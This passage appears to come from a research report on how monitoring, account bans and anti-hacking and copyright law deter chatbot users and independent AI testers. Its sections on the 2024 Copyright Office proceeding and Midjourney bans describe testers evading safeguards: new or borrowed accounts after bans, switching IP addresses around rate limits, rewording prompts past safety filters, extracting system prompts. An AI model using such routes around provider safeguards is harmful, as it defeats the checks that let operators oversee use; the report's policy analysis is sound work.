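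The results may differ because posts and code have an audience and browsing doesn't. Prompts are closer to browsing, unless several people share the account. But none of these studies involved a watcher who could punish anyone, and an AI company can. The most useful field experiment would be to tell a random sample of a chatbot's real customers that the company monitors their prompts, and then track what they ask.

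### Fear and conformity

In lawyers' standard account of chilling effects, which Frederick Schauer set out in 1978, people avoid lawful acts because they fear legal punishment and can't be sure what the law forbids. Daniel Solove later added the fear of privacy harms, such as ending up on a watch list or having one's reading habits exposed. In both accounts, people weigh a risk and decide it isn't worth taking.

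Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that this leaves out the more important cause. When people don't know whether an act is allowed or whether anyone is watching, they do what they think others would do in their place. So instead of falling silent, they often say something more conventional.

The idea rests on old experiments in social psychology. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was still, but in the dark it seems to move. People who judged alone gave widely varying answers. In groups of three, where they could hear each other, their answers converged, and they stuck to the group's answer when they were alone again. They used other people's answers as a guide because they were unsure, not because they had any punishment to fear.

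Penney also relies on the "watching eyes" studies, in which people reportedly behave better when they see a picture of eyes. If the effect is real, fear can't explain it, because people know that a picture can't punish them. Penney acknowledges that the evidence is mixed. Northover and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in two meta-analyses and found that such pictures don't make people more generous. Oda replied that they do when participants also learn how much earlier participants gave. A meta-analysis by Dear and colleagues supports the claim that the pictures reduce antisocial behaviour. If Oda is right, the pictures have little effect unless people know the norm. This would fit Penney's theory, but it would weaken the claim that feeling watched is enough to change behaviour.

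Morales and Samahita (2025) provide better evidence in *Conformity and Silence*. In experiments in 2021 and 2023, they asked Americans for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish those views online. People with progressive views were more willing to publish, and participants who knew that their answers might be published expressed less conservative opinions. No authority was threatening the participants, but besides keeping quiet, they moved their stated opinions towards what they took to be acceptable. Fear may still have played a part, since an angry reaction from other people is also a punishment.

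In *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, a reply to Penney, Levy judges a theory partly by the new questions it lets researchers test. One such question is what happens when a company puts a banner above the chat box saying it monitors conversations for misuse.

If fear is the cause, the banner's effect depends on the probability of a sanction and the harm it would do to the user, p and C in the rule given earlier. The banner should mainly affect people who have something to lose and whose requests are close to the limits. Adding a second line saying that reviewers clear most flagged accounts, or that appeals take a day, should bring many of them back. People who already knew about the monitoring should hardly react.

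If conformity is the cause, that reassurance should help less. A line saying that security researchers ask such questions every day should help more, because users would learn what people like them do. The banner could also affect requests that nobody would ever punish, and it would make many of them blander instead of preventing them. Under both accounts, a vague banner should deter more people than a precise one, so that comparison alone couldn't show which account is correct.

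Conformity could also encourage testing. Penney cites research by the psychologist Robert Cialdini showing that people mostly copy those they see as similar to themselves. A red-teamer whose friends all try to bypass safeguards may think this is normal and keep testing. A graduate student working alone, with only the company's usage policy for guidance, will probably follow it more strictly than the company expects.

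Penney still gives fear a role, writing that the two explanations together best account for reactions to targeted surveillance or enforcement. An account warning is one example. Its recipient learns that a ban is now more likely and that the company thinks they have done something wrong, so reassurance about the risk of a ban would address only the first concern.

### How far a tester goes

The model by Daymude and colleagues explains behavior through fear alone, not norms. It implies that red-teamers tone down their most aggressive tests before giving up, and its mathematics shows where such a tester would stop.

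Let *a* be how far someone goes, from 0 for a harmless request to 1 for the most extreme test. The company tolerates anything up to τ. It detects an act with probability ν + (1 − ν)*a*, where ν is the level of surveillance, so it is more likely to notice extreme acts. If it punishes in proportion to the offence, the penalty for a detected act is ψ(*a* − τ), where ψ is the severity. The tester's boldness, β, is the value of going one unit further. The gain from going further stays constant while the expected penalty climbs faster and faster, so there is a best place to stop:

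*a*\* = ½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)]

Suppose tolerance is 0.2, surveillance 0.5, severity 2 and boldness 1.6, which puts the stopping point at 0.4. A tester who wanted to go only to 0.3 does so and accepts the risk, while one who wanted to go to 0.9 stops at 0.4. If the company raises surveillance to 0.7, the stopping point falls to about 0.27.

The company could instead replace its graduated penalties with a flat penalty of 1 for every detected violation, which is what the old scheme imposed at 0.7. With surveillance back at 0.5, testers who wanted to go to between 0.2 and about 0.75 would retreat to 0.2, because they give up little by doing so. Those who wanted to go further would go as far as they like, because retreating would mean giving up a lot and the penalty no longer grows as they go further.

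Applied to AI enforcement, this predicts that a company that replaced warnings and temporary limits with an immediate ban for any violation would lose the moderate tests first, and some of the boldest testers might become more extreme. Malicious users would respond the same way. The company could prevent this escalation with a harsh enough penalty, but it would then lose all testing beyond what it tolerates. In the example, a flat penalty of 2 drives everyone back to 0.2.

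Daymude and colleagues consider Penney's survey broadly consistent with their model, because the threat of severe punishment and the certainty of surveillance each discouraged more people than a law did. The match is loose, since a personal notice implies closer surveillance as well as severe punishment. Their model also has no option to leave, whereas a tester who can switch to an open AI model may do so instead of retreating to 0.2.

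### What people say and what they do

In Penney's survey, 78% of respondents said that government surveillance would make them more careful in their searches. After the Snowden leaks, sensitive Google searches fell by about 4% to 5%. These figures are compatible because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of searches. If 78% of people each dropped one sensitive search in sixteen, the total would fall by about 5%. Similarly, speech could fall by less than 75% even though 75% of respondents said a legal notice would make them less likely to speak.

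People are also poor judges of their own behaviour. Participants in the browsing study thought they spent 6.9 hours a day online, but the extension recorded 2.4. The extension didn't record phone use, but most participants had still overestimated after a correction for that. Lut and colleagues also cite a study by Redmiles and colleagues, in which people said they would install software updates significantly faster than real users did. Penney's respondents may have misjudged their reasons as well. Most of those who wouldn't challenge a mistaken notice, or weren't sure, gave cost as the reason, yet richer respondents were no more willing to challenge one than poorer respondents.

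His ranking of the threats is more reliable than the percentages. The same people answered the same questions about each situation, so a general tendency to exaggerate would raise all the percentages but mostly preserve their order. It is reasonable to expect that a personal warning would deter the people who receive it more than a general notice would, but not that it would deter 75% of them.

Surveys can also miss part of the effect. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, conclude from social psychology studies that people under surveillance conform to what they take to be the group's norms, even when they don't realise it. A tester who had softened her prompts without realising it would sincerely report in a survey that monitoring had changed nothing.

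## What chatbot users know about monitoring and what they still disclose

Monitoring can only deter people who know about it. Stoycheff and Penney told participants about surveillance or asked them to imagine it, but chatbot users mostly have to find out for themselves.

### What users know

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warns users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users of the other four have to find out about human review from a privacy policy or help page.

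Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 American chatbot users for *From Awareness to Practice* and found that they seldom read privacy policies and knew little about them. Frequent users and people with moderate technical experience knew slightly more. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, Reddit and their own friends and colleagues, so the general public may know even less.

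In June 2026, *Survey* (2026), by the search company DuckDuckGo, asked 1,944 US adults online whether they knew six facts about chatbots, including that employees can review chats and that courts and police can subpoena them. Only 25% knew about subpoenas, and 43% knew none of the six facts. A third of self-described active AI users also knew none.

DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in these results because it offers Duck.ai, a chatbot service it markets as private and recommends in the same post. That is a reason to expect questions with alarming answers, but not to think the company made up the numbers. A bigger problem here is that DuckDuckGo gives no separate figure for human review, and none of the six facts concerns classifiers, account bans or a company going to the police on its own initiative. The share of users who know about those could be well above or below 25%.

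### What they disclose

In the same survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among people who called themselves AI enthusiasts.

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 Americans who use ChatGPT at least monthly. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, their agreement averaged 64 with "I have privacy concerns about my conversations with ChatGPT" and 40 with the statement that such chats will stay private. Most respondents (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. These percentages imply that at least 29% of the sample both considered chatbot conversations sensitive and had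 discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT.

In an experiment within the study, each participant read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate and how concerning each one was. Tran and colleagues randomly varied seven details, such as who received the conversations and whether the user had been asked. The table shows how much some of these changes moved the average rating, in points out of 100.

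| Change to the scenario | Appropriate | Concerning |
|---|---|---|
| User not told of the collection, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Personal details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Recipient is a government agency, instead of a hospital | −0.2 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism, instead of improving the product | −1.4 (not significant) | +0.5 (not significant) |

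Participants disliked nearly all the scenarios, and it hardly mattered to them whether a hospital or a government agency received their chats. They objected more when nobody had told them. They rated being informed about as favorably as being asked for consent, which suggests that users would rather know about monitoring than not. But participants were judging what should happen to conversations they had already had, so they could approve of a clear notice and still disclose less after reading one.

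Ordinary users may suspect that someone could see what they type and still disclose this much because the answers are worth it to them. If so, monitoring doesn't chill them. Alternatively, they may disclose this much because they don't know who is monitoring them.

DuckDuckGo's 32% could mean that knowing about outside access deters people from confiding in chatbots, or that it makes no difference. Suppose a quarter of AI users know that outsiders can get at their chats. If none of them confided a secret and 43% of the rest did, the total would be about 32%. It would also be 32% if both groups confided at that rate. Comparing the two groups would help, but DuckDuckGo's published results don't include that comparison, even though it asked the same people about both their knowledge and what they confided. Even that comparison could miss a chilling effect among well-informed users, because keen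 users probably know more about chatbots and also tell them more.

Tran and colleagues' results somewhat favour the first reading, since on average their participants doubted that their chats would stay private. But answers varied widely, and the people who discussed their health may have been the trusting ones. People can also doubt that a chat is private without expecting a ban or a visit from the police. It seems likely that many users have accepted a vague loss of privacy, but that far fewer have ever considered that they could be sanctioned.

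If the second reading is right, a clear notice could start a chilling effect that users' ignorance of monitoring has so far prevented. Christakis recommends telling users in the interface that people may review their chats, and notifying them where feasible when a conversation goes to a reviewer. That would be more honest, but a company that did it might lose some legitimate questions that competitors that disclosed less would still receive.

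Both surveys also miss some of the people most affected by privacy worries. Tran and colleagues recruited only ChatGPT users, and DuckDuckGo's 32% covers only people who use AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half never use chatbots. Most of these non-users gave privacy as a reason, although lack of interest was the most common major reason.

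### Experiments that come close

There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers told a random subset of chatbot users that a classifier, a human reviewer or the police might see their chats, then compared what they typed with what other users typed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that people would hold back when using chatbots without privacy protections, and Christakis writes that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves, but neither provides measurements of this.

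The closest randomised study tested a privacy reassurance rather than a warning about monitoring. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for stress, sleep and similar problems. Half read that the chatbot would collect little personal information and protect what they told it. Separately, half read that it was no substitute for professional care. The privacy promise raised students' sense of protection by 0.91 standard deviations, a large effect, and students who felt more protected were more willing to use the chatbot as a supplement to other help.

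This suggests that a sentence or two on the screen can change how safe a chatbot seems. But the students never chatted with it, and the link between feeling protected and being willing to use it is a correlation. A warning about reviewers may also have a larger or smaller effect than a promise of privacy.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* reports a 2025 experiment in which participants had real conversations with a chatbot on two different days. One version of the chatbot claimed to remember them, and the other treated them as strangers each time. When the first conversation was about emotions, participants felt more comfortable opening up to the version that treated them as strangers. When it was about facts, that difference disappeared, and participants got more enjoyment from the version that claimed to remember them. The prospect of a lasting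 record may therefore matter most when a user has something painful to say and doesn't yet trust the chatbot.

Two small studies added a privacy panel to a simulated chatbot. The panel in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) intercepted each message, highlighted sensitive details and offered ways to protect them. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), seven participants said they had become more cautious about what they submit. One of them had started removing or faking private details before sending a prompt, which barely limits their use of the chatbot because they still ask the question.

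People change their prompts when they know a particular person can read them. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* studied people who shared chatbot accounts, and so had a closer audience than a company's reviewers. One participant felt less free and tried to write more formally and politely because the others could see every word. Some people opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations, which is a form of displacement. Others deliberately left messages for their co-users to find.

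### Referrals to the police

OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might report users to the police, in a short passage of *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post mainly about users in distress. When the company detected someone planning to harm others, a small team would read the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI might refer the case to law enforcement. It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

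By April 2026 OpenAI had replaced "may refer" with the firmer wording described earlier, but it still didn't publish how often it reported users. A spokesperson declined to give a number that summer, according to a press article quoted in Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court*.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI gave its first figure for law enforcement referrals, over 200 between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but didn't commit to including referral counts by country or the number of bans. It also said that ChatGPT would soon be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on hurting someone.

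OpenAI linked to a news report about a farmer in Brazil as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. The man was accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Police held him for 54 days, then released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the reported dates are right, his detention began in June, so this referral was probably not one of the 200.

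The dispute over the missing replies matters to anyone who writes fiction or tests models, because a prompt can look much worse without the conversation around it. Anthropic, like OpenAI, makes such reports. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

For an ordinary user, the risk of referral is tiny. Tran and colleagues cite a figure of over 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, so 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every two million users. The risk is higher for someone who writes about violence every day, but nobody outside the company can work out how much higher. Christakis found in the second part of his study, published in June 2026, that the criteria, volumes and error rates of police referrals were almost entirely hidden from the public.

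There is no good evidence that the announcements changed how people use ChatGPT. Al-Sibai, a writer at Futurism, described people as "incensed" by the first one, but angry posts don't show that anyone stopped using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that the share of US adults using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in the year to February 2026, though Pew had changed the wording of the question. This makes it implausible that users left in large numbers. But there could still be a chilling effect on particular subjects, since a crime novelist who stopped asking about stabbings and kept asking for recipes would still count as a user.

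Crisis services offer a rough comparison, since people who contact them may also fear that someone will call the police. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer said that about 75% of people texting in high-risk situations break off when asked for details such as their surname or address, though he called the figure a guess.

*Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes a study in which participants rated their suicidal thoughts in repeated short surveys, and a researcher checked on those who gave high ratings. Of 81 people who recalled having such thoughts during the surveys, 48 later admitted that they had understated or hidden them. The study had no comparison group without check-ins, and people also hide such thoughts for other reasons, such as shame. Still, the result suggests that how honestly people answer can depend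 on what they expect to happen next.

OpenAI's exception for self-harm should reduce this problem, but only for users who know about the exception. Someone who knows only that OpenAI reports people to the police might avoid mentioning self-harm, even though the company chose to keep that subject private.

### Privacy worries and harmful outputs

These surveys reveal little about whether people will test a model or report its harmful outputs. Privacy worries are mostly about what others will do with facts about one's life. A red-teamer who checks whether Claude will help make a nerve agent reveals almost nothing personal, but Anthropic might mistake the test for a real attempt to make one and close the account. Someone could fear this and still score 0 on every privacy question that Tran and colleagues asked.

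Reporting a flaw also differs from confiding a secret because the reporter wants the company to read the conversation, so employees' access to chats is not a deterrent. Reporters may still hold back because the evidence of the flaw is also evidence that they broke the usage policy, and because of practical obstacles such as finding out where to send it.

Red-teamers are also likely to know more about monitoring than ordinary users do. They study how safeguards respond, so they know that classifiers exist and that accounts get banned. A finding that most people are relaxed because they have never heard of monitoring would not be evidence of how red-teamers behave.

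General privacy concerns matter more for people who come across a harmful output by accident. A nurse who gets a dangerous dosage from ChatGPT has no reason to fear a ban, but she might still decide not to report it if the conversation contains details of a patient.

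## Security researchers under anti-hacking and copyright law

Software security research is the closest precedent for independent testing of AI models. Security researchers also test other people's products, often uninvited, and tell the owners what is wrong. They have worked under the threat of lawsuits for more than two decades. During that time, they have answered surveys about their fears and won some legal protection.

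### Two laws that researchers fear

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, is the main US anti-hacking law. It prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorization or by exceeding the access one has. Violations are crimes, and companies can also sue over them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether violating a website's terms of service was enough to break this law. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that because he was entitled to use the database, he did not violate the Act by searching it for an improper reason.

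A red-teamer who asks Claude forbidden questions from a paid account is in a similar position, because Anthropic lets its customers use the chat window. The legal risk is probably higher for a red-teamer who comes back under another name after a ban, because Anthropic has withdrawn its permission. A prompt that brings up another customer's data would be riskier still.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans people from bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly worried about pirated films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban can apply to someone who breaks the encryption on a car's software to look for flaws, even if they never copy anything unlawfully. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright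 Office. If a chatbot's safety filter counts as a lock, a tester might break the law by getting past it with a cleverly worded prompt.

Researchers have to think about more than these two laws. A 2025 lecture at MIT also covered software licences, terms of service, non-disclosure agreements, export controls and state versions of the CFAA.

The best-known threat under section 1201 followed a contest in 2000 in which the music industry invited people to remove its digital watermarks. A team from Princeton succeeded and had a paper about it accepted, but withdrew the paper after the industry threatened legal action. The team presented it a few months later. For years, most of the evidence for a chilling effect on security research consisted of cases like this one, which show that the effect can happen but not how often it does.

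### What researchers say

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, brought researchers and companies together in 2015 to discuss how people should report software flaws. In 2016, a working group collected survey responses from 414 researchers and 285 software vendors, according to NTIA's *Improving Cybersecurity Through Enhanced Security Disclosure*.

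Sixty percent of the researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. But 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and giving it time to fix the problem. If both percentages cover all 414 researchers, at least 52% cited the legal threat but still generally used coordinated disclosure. Those who had taken another route, such as going public, mostly said they did so because their expectations, especially about communication, had not been met.

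The NTIA report quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation* concluded that fear of legal action "is not a barrier per se" but may change how researchers disclose flaws. Much of the effect would be to move disclosure elsewhere rather than prevent it. If a researcher publishes a flaw on a blog because the vendor might sue, people still learn of it, but the vendor may learn of it at the same time as criminals do.

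The survey can't show how much research never happened, because it asked about disclosure, which comes only after a researcher has found a flaw. It also left out people who had already given up. Suppose 1,000 people would like to test software and 300 never start because they fear a lawsuit. If 60% of the remaining 700 are also afraid, a survey of working researchers would give a figure of 60%, but the figure for the whole group would be 72%.

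Respondents may also differ from other working researchers. Rapid7's *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016), a security company's post about the project, says the security community groaned loudly when NTIA announced the process, because many had already sat through many like it. Researchers who took part anyway were probably more willing than most to cooperate with vendors, so the 92% may be too high. The direction of the error in the 60% is harder to guess, because people with a grievance against a vendor also had a reason to respond.

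In *Under Pressure* (2026), a newer pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% said they or their employer had been threatened with legal action, such as a lawsuit or arrest. The sample was small. It appears to have included only about 20 journalists, since one was a relative newcomer and the other 95% had worked in the field for at least three years.

Longer careers also push the figure up. Someone who faces a 5% chance of a legal threat each year has a 40% chance of at least one within ten years and a 64% chance within twenty. A survey of veterans can therefore find that most have been threatened even when the risk in any one year is modest. Those veterans are still working, but some may have adapted in other ways. About a quarter of the researchers in *Under Pressure* didn't put their names on their reports. Anonymity is one way to continue under threat, though there are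 other reasons to want it.

Interviews are better than surveys at showing how people respond to fear. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* describes a study in which security researchers sometimes reported flaws through intermediaries and sometimes never disclosed them publicly. They also followed self-imposed rules, partly to reduce legal risk and partly to protect other people and their own reputations. This resembles the conformity that Penney describes.

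In 2026, Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas published a study of researchers' experiences with legal risk. *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park's call for interview volunteers, sought people who had faced legal risks under US or UK law, including those who had only had to think seriously about them. That wording could bring in researchers who dropped a project before any company noticed, the group NTIA's survey was most likely to miss. But because the call sought people who had experienced legal risk, the responses can't show what share of all researchers have experienced it.

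The surveys have fairly limited implications for AI testing. Many people who study flaws worry about the law, but most respondents kept working and talking to vendors. The surveys provide much less evidence about students and amateurs, who have no employer's lawyer to call and may give up before they think of themselves as researchers.

### Did legal protection lead to more research?

In 2015, researchers won an exemption from section 1201 that lets them bypass technical locks for good-faith security research, under certain conditions. It didn't take effect for most devices until October 2016, and later rulemakings widened it.

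The CFAA has no similar exemption, but in May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a state prosecutor from bringing charges or a company from suing, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It covers only research into security flaws, and a chatbot's racist advice about loans isn't obviously a security flaw.

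When the department announced the policy, it said it had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research. If that is true, the policy hardly changed the real risk of prosecution, and its value was mostly in reducing the risk that researchers perceived.

The two surveys can't be compared to test whether research increased. NTIA asked about reasons for not working with a vendor, while *Under Pressure* asked about threats people had received, so the rise from 60% to 69% doesn't measure a change. The number of published flaws has risen over the years, but that doesn't settle the question either, because there is also more software to test, better tools for testing it and more companies that pay for reports.

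The most concrete sign of growth is the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacker conference where visitors look for flaws in voting machines. It began in 2017, less than two years after the exemption. Blaze and Bellovin (2026) write in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* that the foundation that runs the event intends to hold it every year if the exemption is renewed. The two professors helped win the original exemption and want to keep it, so they have an interest in stressing its importance. Russian interference in the 2016 election had also made voting security a national issue just before the event began. Still, a public event built around breaking into voting machines seems unlikely if every visitor risked a lawsuit under section 1201.

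The exemption hasn't ended the legal threats. According to Blaze and Bellovin, copyright holders have threatened one of them with litigation over voting software in the last three years, and software makers have threatened journalists who report on security research. In another *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Specter (2026) cites Park and Thomas as evidence that many researchers still face legal threats and that section 1201 is among their worries. A company can send a threatening letter even when it would lose in court, and an unpaid researcher may give in because a lawyer costs more than the project is worth.

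Comparing countries could provide a better test. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* names Belgium, Malta, the Netherlands and Portugal as EU members with legal protections for this work. If researchers there began reporting more flaws than researchers in neighbouring countries after each law passed, and the gap hadn't already been growing, that would be much stronger evidence than a petition.

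### The request for an AI exemption

The security exemption covers security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a model for racial bias or pornographic output. Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for a new exemption for research on bias in generative AI. Supporters then widened the request. They included HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting software flaws, the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics that included Longpre. In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4*, a letter sent after a meeting with officials, the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) backed an exemption for research into whether AI is trustworthy, as well as into its security and safety. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner also wrote to stress the value of such research.

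The opponents came mostly from the entertainment and software industries, and no AI company filed an objection in its own name. They included the organisations behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which feared that an exemption for any device with AI in it would cover disc players. They also argued that the supporters hadn't identified a technical lock that anyone needed to break. In their view, the obstacle for researchers was the companies' terms of service, and the Copyright Office has no power over those.

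The supporters filed several kinds of evidence that researchers were holding back, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) goes through in detail:

- *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension. The researchers ran a smaller test on Ernie instead.
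- An article on image generators described how Midjourney had banned one of its authors, who opened new accounts and finished the project.
- Longpre and colleagues wrote that the risk of legal action and of losing accounts discouraged research, but gave no example of a project that someone had dropped because of section 1201.

The Ernie case is the most useful of these for measuring a chilling effect because the researchers said what they had planned, what they did instead and why. They ran a smaller experiment than planned on that one chatbot. But they were worried about their account, and they didn't mention copyright law. They also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

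The supporters' own material also contained evidence of displacement. Longpre and colleagues noted that independent testing had concentrated on Meta's models, which researchers can download and run without an account. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, took this as a sign that the problem was confined to models that companies run on their own servers. This concentration is also a drawback, because flaws in a downloadable model may differ from those in the chatbots that most people use.

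### Why the Copyright Office refused

Perlmutter recommended against the exemption in October 2024. She called the research valuable and thought it probably didn't infringe copyright, but she concluded that section 1201 wasn't holding it back. The exemption's supporters had to show that researchers could lawfully do the work if not for that section. She considered three barriers they had named and found that the section probably applied to none of them.

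| Barrier | How testers get past it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account requirement | Open a new account after a ban or borrow a colleague's | They use a valid password, and most courts that have considered this don't count it as breaking a lock |
| Limit on how fast users can send requests | Wait between requests or switch internet addresses | Waiting complies with the limit, which controls speed and not access |
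| Safety filters and training | Reword the prompt | The system processes it like any other prompt, and a nearly endless variety of prompts get through |

Perlmutter said that hacking into a company's login system, by contrast, could violate section 1201. She also made clear that she wasn't approving of people who return after a ban.

NTIA, which advises the Office on exemptions, agreed with her about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about some jailbreaks. Companies often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA argued that a researcher who tricks the chatbot into revealing them bypasses an access control, so it supported an exemption. It also gave weight to academics who said that section 1201 deterred them independently of any fear of losing their accounts.

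The two agencies disagreed about deterrence as well as copyright. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers", and Perlmutter treated this as evidence that an exemption wouldn't help. NTIA replied that breaking a user agreement may carry a lighter penalty than violating section 1201, so the law could still add to the deterrent.

Both could be right about different people. Suppose two researchers each see a 10% chance of losing an account worth $5,000 and a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $40,000. The expected costs are $500 and $400, or $900 together. The first values the project at $700 and gives it up, but would go ahead if an exemption removed the fear of a lawsuit. The second values it at $400 and gives it up either way. Perlmutter's argument fits only the second, and the evidence didn't show how many researchers there were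 of each kind.

She didn't insist on proof that anyone had threatened a researcher with a lawsuit, but she gave heavy weight to the lack of a single concrete example because she doubted that such a lawsuit could succeed. This may seem unfair, since abandoned projects leave few traces and people may not want to tell a government office that they had planned to break a company's rules. But several supporters were researchers in the field and had months to find one colleague who had dropped a project on a lawyer's advice. Their evidence made a decent case that suspensions hamper research, but a weak case that section 1201 does.

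Perlmutter had a further reservation, based on a difference between chatbots and the products covered by earlier software security exemptions. Those exemptions were meant for things people had lawfully acquired, such as a router or a voting machine. A chatbot runs on the company's computers, and every test uses computing power that the company pays for. An exemption for unauthorised testing would have given researchers legal cover on machines they had no right to use, and she worried about abuse and the effect on free or cheap services. The supporters' proposed wording avoided this problem by covering research done with the operator's permission, but someone with permission wouldn't need the exemption.

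The Librarian of Congress adopted the recommendation in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Office did recommend new or wider exemptions in four categories.

Some supporters of the rejected exemption welcomed the Copyright Office's reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* described it as good news because the Office had said that common research techniques alone don't violate section 1201. In HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, Cohen also said the decision reduced researchers' legal risk. A researcher who reads the decision should indeed expect a smaller chance of losing a lawsuit under section 1201. Perlmutter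 noted that an exemption might even have backfired by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

But her reading doesn't bind a court, and she based it on what she repeatedly called a thin record. NTIA's disagreement also gives a company's lawyers an argument against someone who extracts a system prompt. The decision also doesn't protect a researcher from the CFAA, a contract claim or the loss of an account. Only the AI companies can remove most of that risk, by promising not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith.

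### The 2027 round

The security research exemption is on course to be renewed for October 2027 to October 2030. In October 2026, after reviewing 43 renewal petitions, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register of Copyrights would recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review because opponents objected (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026).

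Petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and the Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, and the disputed renewal, into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due a month later. In 2024 Perlmutter invited AI researchers to try again if they could show that section 1201 itself harms their work. The most persuasive evidence would be a specific project that someone dropped or cut back, with a record from the time showing that they feared section 1201 but would have accepted the risk to their account.

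## Suspended accounts among early testers of generative AI

The best-documented suspensions of AI testers in 2023 and 2024 involve one company, Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator. In an early case, Midjourney banned Justin T. Brown, a video editor and satirist in Los Angeles, after he made realistic fake photographs of Donald Trump, Barack Obama and other politicians cheating on their spouses. According to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023), he wanted to show that the technology could be used as a weapon, and the series took him a little over an hour. It is debatable whether he was testing the model or misusing it, because he exposed a real weakness by publishing fake images of real people, as a malicious user would.

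### Southen's accounts

In December 2023, film concept artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney's newest version produced near copies of film stills, including one from *Joker*, and he posted the images on X. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote on his blog that Midjourney revoked Southen's access and wiped his image history the same day.

The two men then worked together for two weeks. Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, which IEEE Spectrum published in January 2024, describes how they made their prompts less and less explicit. At first Southen named a film. Later prompts named no film or character and still produced a recognisable Darth Vader. Eventually the word "screencap" alone produced images that closely resembled frames from well-known films, so a customer could infringe copyright without intending to.

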